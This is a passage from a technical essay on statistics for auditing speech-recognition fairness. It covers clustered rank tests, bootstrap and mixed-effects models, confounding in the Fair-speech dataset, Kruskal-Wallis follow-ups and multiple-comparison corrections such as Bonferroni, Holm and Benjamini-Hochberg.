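Datta and Satten's test is based on picking one recording at random from each person. Those recordings are independent, so an ordinary rank-sum statistic can be used. The test uses a formula to average this statistic over every possible set of picks, so no actual sampling is needed. It estimates the variance from the differences between people. Each person counts equally, however many recordings they made, so the test remains valid when the number of recordings is related to the error rate, a situation called informative cluster size. This is plausible in speech, because people may repeat a command that a system misunderstands, or give up after a few attempts.

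In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, both tests had false-positive rates near 5%. Extra recordings per person added less power when those recordings were more strongly correlated. With 20 people per group and a fixed gap between the groups, going from two recordings per person to five raised the power of Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test from 64% to 92% when recordings of the same person had a correlation of 0.1. When the correlation was 0.5, power rose only from 53% to 64%.

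The two tests can also disagree. Jiang and colleagues applied them to 224 eyes from 121 patients, comparing the severity of an eye disease in people with and without a rare gene variant. Rosner, Glynn and Lee's test gave a p-value of 0.065 and Datta and Satten's gave 0.006. An auditor should choose between them before seeing the results. Datta and Satten's test suits a fairness audit better because it weights people equally. But it compares single recordings drawn from different people, so variation between one person's recordings pulls its index towards 0.5. One error rate per person describes more directly how each person fares.

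Du and colleagues propose a third design that keeps more of the detail. For each pair of people from opposite groups, their method calculates a probabilistic index between the two people's measurements, then models it as the difference between two hidden levels, one for each person. On the leukaemia data, the method identified 6 proteins in one type of cell and 19 in another, while the rank-sum test on one value per child found none. The gain comes from assuming that the hidden levels follow a normal distribution.

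An auditor who prefers confidence intervals can use the blockwise bootstrap, which resamples whole speakers, each with all of their recordings. Liu and Peng tested it on a related question, the difference in WER between two systems transcribing the same recordings. They simulated 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30, with a correlation parameter of 0.4 within each block. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference in 95% of data sets. The ordinary bootstrap's interval contained it in 41.2%, and the blockwise bootstrap's in 95.9%. Even with a correlation parameter of only 0.05 in blocks of 30, the ordinary interval contained the true difference in just 78.1% of data sets.

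On recordings of real meetings, the blockwise bootstrap more than doubled the standard error, from 0.067 to 0.153 percentage points. The new system's 1.80-point advantage was significant with either standard error. Liu and Peng treated each speaker in each meeting as a separate block, so anyone who attended several meetings counted as several people, and even the larger standard error may be too small. A demographic audit should resample people separately within each group.

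### Mixed-effects Poisson regression

The model of Liu and colleagues keeps every recording and describes the number of errors in each one:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other variables

The first term makes the expected errors proportional to the number of words. Raising *e* to the power of the difference between two group effects gives the ratio of the two groups' error rates. The speaker effect raises or lowers the error rate in all of one person's recordings. The model treats speaker effects as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its standard deviation from the data. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed group effects, which are the quantities of interest, with random speaker effects. Given these effects, the errors in each recording follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for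 counts that, unlike a binomial distribution, allows more errors than words.

A normal distribution of speaker effects is a reasonable starting point, since Katkov and Liotta's per-speaker rates fit a lognormal curve. But the 5.2% in the simulation is a best case, because Liu and colleagues generated the data from the same model they then fitted. Jahan, Moro-Velazquez and colleagues built a similar model for systems that check a person's identity by voice in *Model-Based Fairness Metric for Speaker Verification*, and their simulated data did not match the fitted model exactly. When speakers differed strongly, the model cut false positives from 31.5% to 15.2%, still three times the intended rate.

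The Poisson model also assumes that the variance of the error counts equals their mean. Recognisers sometimes invent whole sentences, which pushes the variance above the mean. Liu uses a Poisson model for inserted words and a binomial model for deleted and substituted words, which together cannot outnumber the words spoken.

The assumption that speaker effects vary equally in both groups is more worrying for a fairness audit. Suppose the typical speaker has the same error rate in both groups, but the standard deviation of the speaker effects is 0.4 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The group effects are then equal, but group B's mean error rate is 27% higher because, for the same median, a lognormal distribution with a wider spread has a higher mean. A model with a single standard deviation can miss much of that difference. Auditors who fit the model should let the spread differ between groups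 and report the mean per-person error rates beside the ratio.

*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) uses this type of regression to rank speech recognisers on a public leaderboard that combines accuracy and fairness in one score. To save computing time, it runs on a tenth of a large collection (2,648 of 26,471 recordings). If the sample still includes most of the speakers, the loss of precision should be modest, because extra recordings from the same speakers add little.

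### Two systems on the same people

If two systems transcribe the same people, an auditor can compare the two error rates for each person, which cancels out the differences between people. The rank-based test for this paired design is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Mann-Whitney test assumes the two sets of error rates are independent, so it doesn't use the pairing.

Suppose a new version of a system lowers the error rate for five of six people, by 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1 percentage points, and raises it by 0.5 points for the sixth. The auditor ranks the changes by size from 1 (smallest) to 6 and adds up the ranks for each direction, which gives 20 for the improvements and 1 for the deterioration. If the versions are equivalent, there are 64 equally likely patterns of signs, as with Muller and Roberts's six speakers. Two of them give a deterioration total of 1 or less, and two more are equally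 extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625.

The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetrical around zero, so a skewed set of differences can produce a significant result even when their mean or median is zero. The result can also change if the auditor takes logarithms of the error rates, because this can change how the differences rank. A fall from 40% to 30% is larger than a fall from 4% to 2% in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. Taking logarithms doesn't affect the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the rates themselves.

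The signed-rank test can check whether an update reduced errors within a demographic group, but it cannot compare groups, because their members are different people. To test whether the update narrowed the gap between two groups, the auditor calculates each person's improvement and compares the groups' improvements with a Welch or rank-based test for independent groups. A significant improvement in only one group does not show that the gap narrowed, since the test may have had less power in the smaller group.

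### When the groups differ in other ways

Even a test that handles dependence correctly can mislead if the groups differ in age, microphone, background noise or what they said. A variable that affects errors and is unevenly distributed between the groups is a confounder. Liu and colleagues ran another simulation to measure the effect. Two groups had the same underlying 5% error rate and 5,000 independent ten-word recordings each, but some recordings had a feature that raised errors by 11%. They compared a bootstrap that left out this feature with a Poisson regression that included it.

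| Share of recordings with the feature | Average ratio of error rates, unadjusted | False positives, unadjusted | False positives, Poisson regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

More data would not help. With four times as many recordings, the unadjusted test in the last row would find a gap almost every time, because the groups' error rates in the sample do differ by 8%. The result is a false positive only if the question is about the effect of group membership apart from the feature.

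Whether to adjust therefore depends on where the imbalance comes from. In LibriSpeech, men and women read from different books, which has nothing to do with how the system treats them, so it makes sense to adjust for what they read. Liu did this using the model's own numerical representation of each sentence, and the ratio of men's to women's errors in Test-Other fell from 1.13 to 1.02. But if members of one group own cheaper phones in daily life, adjusting for recording quality hides errors they will experience.

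Dialect poses the same problem more strongly. Koenecke and colleagues measured how many features of African American Vernacular English each speaker used. According to Herron and colleagues, they also found that error rates for Black speakers in Rochester were close to those for white speakers. An auditor who adjusts for dialect learns whether anything else contributes to the gap, which can guide a developer. But even if the gap disappears after this adjustment, people who speak the dialect still get higher error rates.

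### The Fair-speech re-analysis

Fair-speech is a collection that Meta released to make such comparisons easier. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands in their own words and to state their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Large gaps appeared on every attribute. These are the lowest and highest error rates for the large version of Whisper:

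| Attribute | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, 3.9% | Men, 7.9% |
| Age | 46 to 65, 3.7% | 31 to 45, 7.5% |
| Ethnicity | Asian, 3.7% | Black, 9.5% |
| First language | Other than English, 3.8% | English, 6.1% |

There is no obvious reason for people aged 31 to 45 to have twice the error rate of people aged 46 to 65, since adult voices change little in middle age. Most studies also find that recognisers do worse, not better, on non-native speakers. These results may arise because the attributes are correlated in the collection. For example, many more of the Black participants' recordings come from men than from women.

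Veliche and colleagues analysed another of their systems with a mixed-effects Poisson model and estimated that men's error rate was 1.39 times women's, with an interval from 1.26 to 1.53. The model included a speaker effect but, as they describe it, only one demographic attribute at a time. A speaker effect corrects the uncertainty for repeated recordings but does not adjust for an imbalance in ethnicity.

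Herron and colleagues re-analysed the collection with three recognisers. They calculated error rates per speaker and compared only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except one, for example men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income and first language. The differences by age and gender disappeared. Only ethnicity showed consistent differences, with higher error rates for Black speakers and lower ones for white speakers. When speakers were grouped by both first language and ethnicity, all three recognisers did worse on Black native speakers of English than on any other group. This largely explains why native speakers as a whole had seemed to have higher error rates than non-native speakers.

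The finding about Black speakers is stronger than the finding that gender doesn't matter. Four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups and three income bands already make 168 combinations, with an average of 3.5 people in each. The researchers' own sample-size example has about 35 per group. Groups this small can reveal only a large or very consistent gap. The researchers also describe each data point in their chart caption as a significant difference on its own, so the average may leave out small gaps.

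The ethnic mix of men and women would have to differ extremely to explain the whole gender gap. Outside the Black group, Whisper's WER averages about 4.0%. If every Black participant had been a man, the ethnic mix alone would give men a WER of about 7.6%, still slightly below the observed 7.9% (a rough calculation, weighting ethnic groups by their number of recordings). Some Black participants were women, so men probably did worse than women within at least one ethnic group. The averages in Herron and colleagues' study give every combination of attributes similar weight, so they could dilute a large gap confined to Black men. Herron and colleagues did find that gender gaps varied widely between combinations; women did much worse in some and men in others.

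Their data cleaning may also have mattered. They removed speakers and recordings whose error rates exceeded a cutoff of three standard deviations, along with all recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise. Dropping extreme speakers is especially risky when the groups are unequal. If the cutoff applies to all speakers together, the group with the highest error rates loses the most people and its gap shrinks. If it applies within each group, its effect depends on the group's size. In a sample of n people, nobody can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten people that limit is 2.85, so the rule can never remove anybody from a group that small.

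These exclusions would tend to shrink a gap for Black speakers, but the gap remained, so it probably wasn't caused by a few unusual people. For age and gender, nobody can tell from the cleaned data how much of the original gap the exclusions removed. The researchers could have shown this by reporting the results with and without the excluded speakers.

### Adjusting a rank test for other variables

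The most direct adjustment is to choose comparable people. Koenecke and colleagues used propensity scores to match recordings from Black and white speakers so that the two sets had similar distributions of age and gender. A propensity score estimates how likely a person is to belong to one group instead of the other, given their other characteristics. Matching discards everyone without a counterpart, and some groups overlap too little to match well. Herron and colleagues add that the two sets were balanced on age and on gender separately but not on the combination, so one set could still have had more older women. If the auditor pairs individual people, each pair yields one difference, and the signed-rank test can be applied to those differences.

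Stratification keeps more of the data. The auditor divides people into strata, such as headset users and phone users, and compares the groups only within each stratum. Suppose group A has 30 headset users and 10 phone users, and group B has 10 and 30. Every phone user has a higher error rate than every headset user, but the two groups do equally well on the same equipment. If the auditor ignores equipment and compares every person in A with every person in B, the person from B has the higher rate in 1,200 of the 1,600 pairs, which gives an index of 0.75 and a p-value of about 0.0001. Within each stratum, the index is exactly 0.5.

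Van Elteren published the standard stratified version of the rank-sum test in 1960. It ranks people separately within each stratum, and SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, a software manual, gives the formula for combining the results:

T = Σ Sₖ / (nₖ + 1)

Here Sₖ is one group's rank sum in stratum k, and nₖ is the number of people in that stratum. The statistic is equivalent to a weighted average of the strata's probabilistic indices, an estimate that *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) calls the "win probability". Among strata of the same size, evenly divided ones get more weight. For example, ten people against ten have about five times the weight of one against nineteen. A stratum with members of only one group has no weight.

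SAS's *Van Elteren test for nonparametric two-way analysis* notes that the test needs a large sample overall but not within each stratum. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so if a system does worse on men in one ethnic group and on women in another, the test may detect neither gap. Auditors should therefore also report the index for each stratum.

Stratification works poorly when there are many variables. In *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies*, Zonneveld, Aigner and colleagues (2020) simulated outcomes on a seven-step scale with five confounders and no true difference between groups. They compared full stratification, stratification into four levels of a propensity score, and ordinal regression (described below). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the estimated index missed the true value of 0.5 by more than 0.05.

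| Confounders | People | Full stratification | Propensity-score strata | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes/no variables (32 strata) | 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Five yes/no variables (32 strata) | 250 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Five continuous variables (up to 1,024 strata) | 1,000 | 41.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Five continuous variables (up to 1,024 strata) | 250 | 91.0 | 34.5 | 32.2 |

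With 1,024 strata and 1,000 people, most strata hold one person or none, leaving few pairs to compare. Cutting a continuous variable such as age into four bands also leaves some confounding within each band. Most speech audits have a few hundred people at most, and at 250 people every method's estimate was off by more than 0.05 in at least a fifth of runs.

*Covariate Adjustment for Wilcoxon Two Sample Statistic and Test* (Lou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the Mann-Whitney statistic for other variables without assuming any model, but the method's guarantees do not cover audits of demographic groups. Lou, Shao and colleagues designed it for clinical trials, where random assignment ensures that treatment groups differ in age or sex only by chance, and it uses those chance differences to make the estimate more precise. People are not randomly assigned to demographic groups, so the groups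 in an audit can differ systematically.

Proportional-odds regression, the ordinal regression in the table, adjusts for several variables without strata. It treats error rates as ordered categories, and each distinct rate can be its own category. It assumes that being in group B rather than group A multiplies the odds of having an error rate above a cutoff by the same number at every cutoff. It makes the same assumption about the effects of age, equipment and other variables. Only the order of the error rates affects the estimated group effect, as in a rank test.

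The resemblance is exact in one respect. If group is the only predictor, a standard test of its effect in this model has the Wilcoxon statistic as its numerator, which *What Does a Statistical Method Assume* credits to a 1980 paper by McCullagh. Harrell (2021), in *If You Like the Wilcoxon Test You Must Like the Proportional Odds*, describes the Wilcoxon test as a special case of the model and argues that anyone content with the test should accept the model too. An auditor can convert the odds ratio (OR) into an approximate probabilistic index with a formula that Zonneveld and colleagues use:

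index = OR × (OR − 1 − ln OR) / (OR − 1)²

An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to an index of about 0.61.

Like the other methods in this section, the regression needs either one error rate per person or a speaker effect. Its main assumption, that the odds ratio between groups is the same at every cutoff, fails when a system breaks down completely for a few members of one group. The odds of an error rate above 50% might then be ten times as high in group B while the odds of a rate above 2% are the same in both groups, and a single odds ratio would hide this difference. An easy check is to calculate the odds ratio separately at several cutoffs.

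## What happens to significance when many groups are compared at once?

Most audits compare more than two groups. Fair-speech has seven ethnic groups, which form 21 pairs, and ten accents would form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. If a system serves all ten accents equally well and an auditor tests every pair at a threshold of 0.05, the auditor should expect 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average.

Comparing every pair among ten groups takes 45 tests, which are not independent because each group takes part in nine of them. If one group's sample happens to contain several people with unusually high error rates, that group will look worse than many of the others at once. False positives therefore come in clusters, and more audits have none than if the tests were independent. For ten large groups of equal size tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%, compared with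 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%, for independent tests. Audits with at least one false positive have three or four on average.

Testing only the largest gap doesn't avoid the multiple-comparisons problem, because picking that gap means comparing all the groups. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, calculates error rates for every subgroup and applies Fisher's exact test to the pair that is furthest apart. With ten large groups that have the same true error rate, testing the most extreme pair at 0.05 would give a false positive about 63% of the time, so a significant result without a correction would be weak evidence. The audit's largest gap was not significant, and a correction could only have raised its p-value, so the finding of no significant difference stands.

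### The Kruskal-Wallis test and its follow-ups

In 1952 Kruskal and Wallis published an extension of the Mann-Whitney test to three or more groups. The auditor ranks all N people together and compares each group's mean rank, R̄ᵢ, with the overall mean rank:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ (R̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

If all the groups have the same distribution, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic H roughly follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus one. For ten groups, a value above 16.9 is significant at 0.05. With two groups, the test gives the same p-value as the normal approximation to the Mann-Whitney test.

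A significant H indicates that the groups differ somewhere but not which ones do, so researchers usually follow it with tests on pairs. Dunn's test keeps the ranks from the whole pool and compares two groups' mean ranks:

z = (R̄_A − R̄_B) / √[(N(N + 1)/12) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

A Mann-Whitney test on each pair of groups leaves everyone else out and ranks the two groups afresh. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) recommends Dunn's test instead, because pairwise tests don't use the same ranks as the Kruskal-Wallis test. Dunn's test does use those ranks, so its comparison of groups A and B also depends on who else is in the data, which is awkward for an audit.

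Suppose an audit covers 80 people in four groups of 20:

| Group | Error rates | Ranks among all 80 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 1% to 2%, 10 at 12% to 13% | 1 to 10 and 71 to 80 | 40.5 |
| B | 8% to 9% | 51 to 70 | 60.5 |
| C and D, evenly mixed | 3% to 6% | 11 to 50 | 30.5 each |

In a comparison of four groups, half of group A has lower error rates than everyone in B, and the other half has higher rates. The probabilistic index for A and B is exactly 0.5, and the Mann-Whitney p-value is 1. The Kruskal-Wallis test across all four groups gives H = 22.2 and p < 0.0001, and Dunn's test of A against B gives z = 2.72 and p = 0.0065. Multiplying that p-value by six, for the six pairs, still gives only 0.039. B comes out as worse served than A only because everyone in B has a higher rate than everyone in C and D, while only half of A does. Without C and D, the mean ranks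 of A and B would be equal.

When a post-hoc test uses mean ranks, the result for two groups can depend on which other groups are included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) gives an example from a related setting, where several algorithms run on the same data sets. Two algorithms have a p-value of 1 when compared directly, but they differ significantly once three more are added to the ranking. Pairwise tests avoid this problem, so they seem the better choice for an audit, preferably Brunner-Munzel tests because groups often differ in spread.

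An auditor who corrects the pairwise tests properly doesn't need the Kruskal-Wallis test. Some researchers instead run uncorrected pairwise tests only when the Kruskal-Wallis test is significant. That limits false positives when all the groups are the same. But if one group of ten has higher error rates and the other nine are the same, the test will be significant in a large sample, and the 36 uncorrected tests among those nine groups will produce 1.8 false positives on average at the 0.05 level.

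### Circular results

Pairwise comparisons can also produce results that fit no ranking. Take three groups of three people with these error rates, in percent:

A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8}, C = {3, 5, 7}

A member of group A has a higher error rate than a member of group B in 5 of the 9 possible pairs, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. So A does worse than B, B does worse than C, and C does worse than A.

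Three people per group are too few to prove anything, but larger samples would not remove the circular ranking if the populations followed the same pattern. If a third of each group had error rates close to each of that group's three values, and the auditor recruited 1,000 people per group, each pairwise Mann-Whitney test would give z ≈ 4.3. All three results would be highly significant, but the auditor could not name the worst-served group.

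*Success-Odds* (2020) illustrates the same paradox with three dice and suggests comparing each die with a mixture of all three, which is roughly what the Kruskal-Wallis test does. Here every group has a mean rank of 5 in the pool, so H is zero. But the pool's make-up depends on how many people the auditor recruited from each group, and according to *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (2018), rank tests can give paradoxical results when groups differ in size.

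For example, suppose the auditor recruits 300 people from A, 300 from B and 2,400 from C, and the samples match the populations. The pool is now mostly C, and B's members tend to have higher error rates than C's while A's tend to have lower ones, so B gets a high mean rank and A a low one. The Kruskal-Wallis p-value falls to about 0.004. Dunn's test finds B's error rates significantly higher than A's (z ≈ 3.3), but a Mann-Whitney test on the 600 people in A and B finds A's significantly higher than B's (z ≈ 2.4). *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* instead uses pseudo-ranks, the ranks people would have if every group counted equally in the pool, which make the three groups' mean ranks equal again.

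Circular rankings can arise only when some groups' distributions cross, so they cannot occur if every pair of groups is stochastically ordered. Rankings by mean are never circular, and in this example all three means are 5%. An auditor who wants to rank many groups can therefore use their mean error rates or compare each group with the same equally weighted pool.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

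There are two common ways to limit false positives across many comparisons. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods control the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family of tests that the correction covers. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

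Suppose an audit produces the ten p-values below. Seven of them are significant at 0.05 without a correction.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
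| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In a Bonferroni correction, the auditor divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005, and compares every p-value with the result. Each test then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive among the ten tests can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, which is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

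In Holm's method, the auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The fourth p-value, 0.012, exceeds 0.05/7 (about 0.0071), so only the first three are significant. To see why the divisor can shrink, suppose four of the ten null hypotheses are true. Before reaching the first of those four, the auditor can have rejected at most six others, so the divisor is still at least four. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the four p-values to be at or below 0.05/4, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni's and has the same guarantee, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that matching confidence intervals are simple to calculate.

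The auditor applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by sorting the ten p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a threshold, its position times 0.05/10. The last p-value at or below its threshold is the sixth, 0.028 against 0.030, so the auditor declares it and all smaller ones significant. The reasoning is that a cutoff of 0.030 across ten tests should let through at most 0.3 false positives on average, which is 5% of the six significant results. A p-value can miss its own threshold and still be significant if a later one meets its threshold. If the fifth had been 0.026 instead of 0.018, it would have exceeded its threshold of 0.025 but still been significant because the sixth passed.

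The 5% is an average over many audits and doesn't describe these six results. When no real gaps exist, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. In that case the method offers the same protection as Bonferroni's. It becomes more lenient as the number of real gaps grows.

Software often prints adjusted p-values. For the fourth result, 0.012, the adjusted values are 0.12 for Bonferroni (multiplying by ten), 0.084 for Holm (multiplying by seven) and 0.030 for Benjamini-Hochberg (multiplying by 10/4). The auditor compares these with 0.05, because comparing them with 0.005 would correct for the ten comparisons twice.

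Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix p-values that were already wrong. In the previous section's example with 50 recordings per person, a test on recordings had a false-positive rate of 42% instead of 5%. At the Bonferroni threshold for 45 tests, 0.0011, its false-positive rate would still be about 18%. An audit with no real gaps between groups would produce about eight false positives on average, rather than the 0.05 the auditor expects.

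### When the tests share groups

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods work whatever the dependence between tests. Pairwise tests among the same ten groups are correlated, some positively and some negatively. If group A's sample happens to have high error rates, the gaps A − B and A − C both increase, and in equal groups their correlation is 0.5. If B's sample happens to have high rates, A − B decreases and B − C increases, and the correlation between those gaps is −0.5.

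The Benjamini-Hochberg method has classical guarantees of controlling the false discovery rate when the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence (*Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, 2025). Pairwise tests between groups meet neither condition. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) states that two-sided tests with any correlation do not meet the positive-dependence condition, nor do one-sided tests with negative correlations.

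Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the tests. The auditor divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. *A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) recommends this version for pairwise comparisons. But it makes the thresholds much stricter, since the divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 4.4 for 45. In the ten-test example, only the p-value of 0.001 would remain significant, one fewer than with Bonferroni's method.

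The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure seems reasonable for screening many groups. *Asymptotic false discovery control of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for pairwise comparisons* (2017) establishes that it controls the false discovery rate in the limit, but this doesn't guarantee control in an audit of five small groups. *Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise and when it does not* (2026) also cites work in which the procedure fails to control the false discovery rate for correlated two-sided tests. If a single false accusation would do serious harm, Holm's method is safer and needs no assumption about dependence between the tests.

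An auditor can also use the correlation between tests to relax a familywise correction, but the gain is small. For ten large groups of equal size, Bonferroni's method requires |z| above 3.26 in each of the 45 tests. Tukey's method, which uses the exact distribution of the largest gap between ten group means, requires 3.16, about the same as a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests.

### The price in power

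Suppose an auditor wants 80% power to detect a probabilistic index of 0.65. By Noether's formula, a single test at 0.05 needs 59 people per group. With a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, the threshold falls to 0.0011 and each test needs 125 people per group. If the auditor recruits only 59 people per group and applies the correction anyway, power for any one pair falls from 80% to about 33%.

An audit needs fewer people if it tests fewer pairs. An auditor could compare each of nine groups with one reference group, or compare each group with everyone else. The table shows how many people each design needs with ten equal groups, 80% power and a Bonferroni correction.

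| Design | Tests | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1 | 59 |
| Nine groups against one reference group | 9 | 97 |
| Every pair | 45 | 125 |
| Each group against all others, if one group is worse served | 10 | 55 |
| Each group against all others, if five groups are worse served | 10 | 178 |

Comparing each group with everybody else works very well if one group stands apart, because the other nine form a large comparison sample. It works badly if half the groups do worse, because each of them is then compared with a mixture that includes four groups served equally badly, and the index shrinks from 0.65 to 0.58. In the reference-group design, the results depend on which group the auditor treats as the norm, and a small or unusual reference sample affects all nine tests.

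*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all remaining cases and applies Bonferroni's correction. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use a narrower comparison group in *meval*, a software toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models, which tests each subgroup against people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. They avoid testing all pairs because they argue that it requires so many corrections that real differences are likely to go unnoticed, and that some pairs, such as "women" against "young women", make little sense. The toolbox calculates p-values with a permutation test that allows for unequal variances, then applies Holm's correction.

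For women under 25, the comparison group is everyone who is neither female nor under 25, which leaves out older women and young men. This makes the contrast sharper but mixes the effects of the two attributes. If a system did worse on young people but performed equally well for both sexes, the test could still find a significant gap for young women, which a reader might mistake for a problem specific to them. An auditor who wants to show that the combination matters should also compare young women with older women and with young men.

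The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size and a limit on how many attributes to combine. Both settings reduce the number of tests, so users should choose them before looking at the results. A test on a very small group may be unable to reach a corrected threshold, which the next section covers.

### Which tests belong to the family?

The result of a correction depends on how many tests the auditor counts together. Suppose the ten p-values in the earlier table came from two attributes, with the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth belonging to accent and the others to age. Applied to each attribute separately, Holm's method finds two significant results in each, for a total of four, compared with three when all ten tests are corrected together. Benjamini-Hochberg finds three in each, the same total of six as before. False discovery control is often less sensitive to the split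 because it depends on the share of low p-values as well as the number of tests.

An auditor could also manipulate the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by adding comparisons with gaps that nobody doubts, which raises the significance threshold for doubtful results. If the auditor added 30 such comparisons, all with tiny p-values, the seventh result (0.045) would move to position 37 out of 40. Its threshold would be 37 × 0.05/40 = 0.046, and it would become significant.

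Published audits differ widely in how they handle multiple comparisons. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested twelve recognisers on speech from the Netherlands and Flanders, nine from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI and three they trained themselves. The speakers were native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native children and adults. Most of them both read aloud and talked to a machine. The researchers fitted gamma regressions to each speaker's WER, with a separate model for each combination of recogniser, language variety and type of speech. Within each model, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to each factor (age, gender, nativeness and regional accent).

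This amounts to 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 settings and up to 192 small families of tests. If every recogniser performed equally well for all groups, nearly ten of those families could be expected to contain a false positive. The main findings are nonetheless secure. Native Dutch children had significantly higher error rates than native teenagers in all 24 comparisons, across twelve recognisers and two types of speech. These results are not independent, because every recogniser transcribed the same speakers, but few would lose significance under a stricter correction.

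Isolated results need more caution. For age, each family contains three comparisons between native groups and one between non-native children and adults. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the largest of four p-values is 0.05, so when the three native gaps are significant, the non-native comparison gets no correction. On Dutch speech, the non-native comparison was significant in only one of 24 results, for one recogniser on one type of speech, which is about what chance would produce.

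Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ran Welch t-tests on every pair of groups and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. They tested each pair four times, using two recognisers that transcribe speech into phonetic symbols and two error rates. One was the phoneme error rate (WER computed on speech sounds), and the other was a version that does not penalise substitutions between similar sounds. Across gender, age, ethnicity and accent, 82 of the 244 tests in their appendix are significant at 0.05. If there were no real differences between groups, about 12 would be expected to be significant by chance.

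Most of the significant results concern accent. Saha and colleagues compared eight groups of speakers in the United States: six regional groups of native speakers and two groups of non-native speakers, from Asia and Latin America. All 48 comparisons between a non-native group and a native region were significant, most of them at p < 0.001. Among the six native regions, 4 of 60 tests were significant, all with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce about three, and none of the four would remain significant under Holm's method. The researchers reasonably describe the native regions as largely indistinguishable.

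They also list ethnicity among their most robust effects, which is harder to defend. The evidence is 24 tests on groups of 6 to 23 people. Five tests were significant, four of them with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. With six pairs of ethnic groups, Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be 0.0083 or less, so at most one result would remain significant even if each combination of recogniser and error measure were corrected separately. Other studies found higher error rates for Black speakers, so the gaps may well be real, but these tests are weak evidence for them.

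*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models for 16 diseases, fixed its family of tests in advance. It planned permutation tests on 15 single attributes, while three combinations of attributes received no p-values. Those combinations turned out to have the largest gaps in the audit, which the researchers report descriptively and don't claim as findings. Following the plan kept them from testing whatever looked striking, but it also left the largest gaps untested. The tables can guide a second audit with new data.

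The family of tests corrected together should match the claim being made. If auditors report a separate verdict on each system, such as "this recogniser serves some groups worse", the family should include every attribute and group that could lead to that verdict. Correcting each attribute separately is enough only if readers will treat each attribute as a separate question. If the headline will be the worst result from twelve systems, the family has to include the tests for all twelve. Auditors who test several error measures should either name one as primary in advance or include them all in the family.

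*The p-filter* (2015) describes a method for controlling the false discovery rate at several levels of grouping at once. In an audit, the method could limit false positives both among individual comparisons and among the attributes reported as showing a gap.

### Flagging groups with false discovery control

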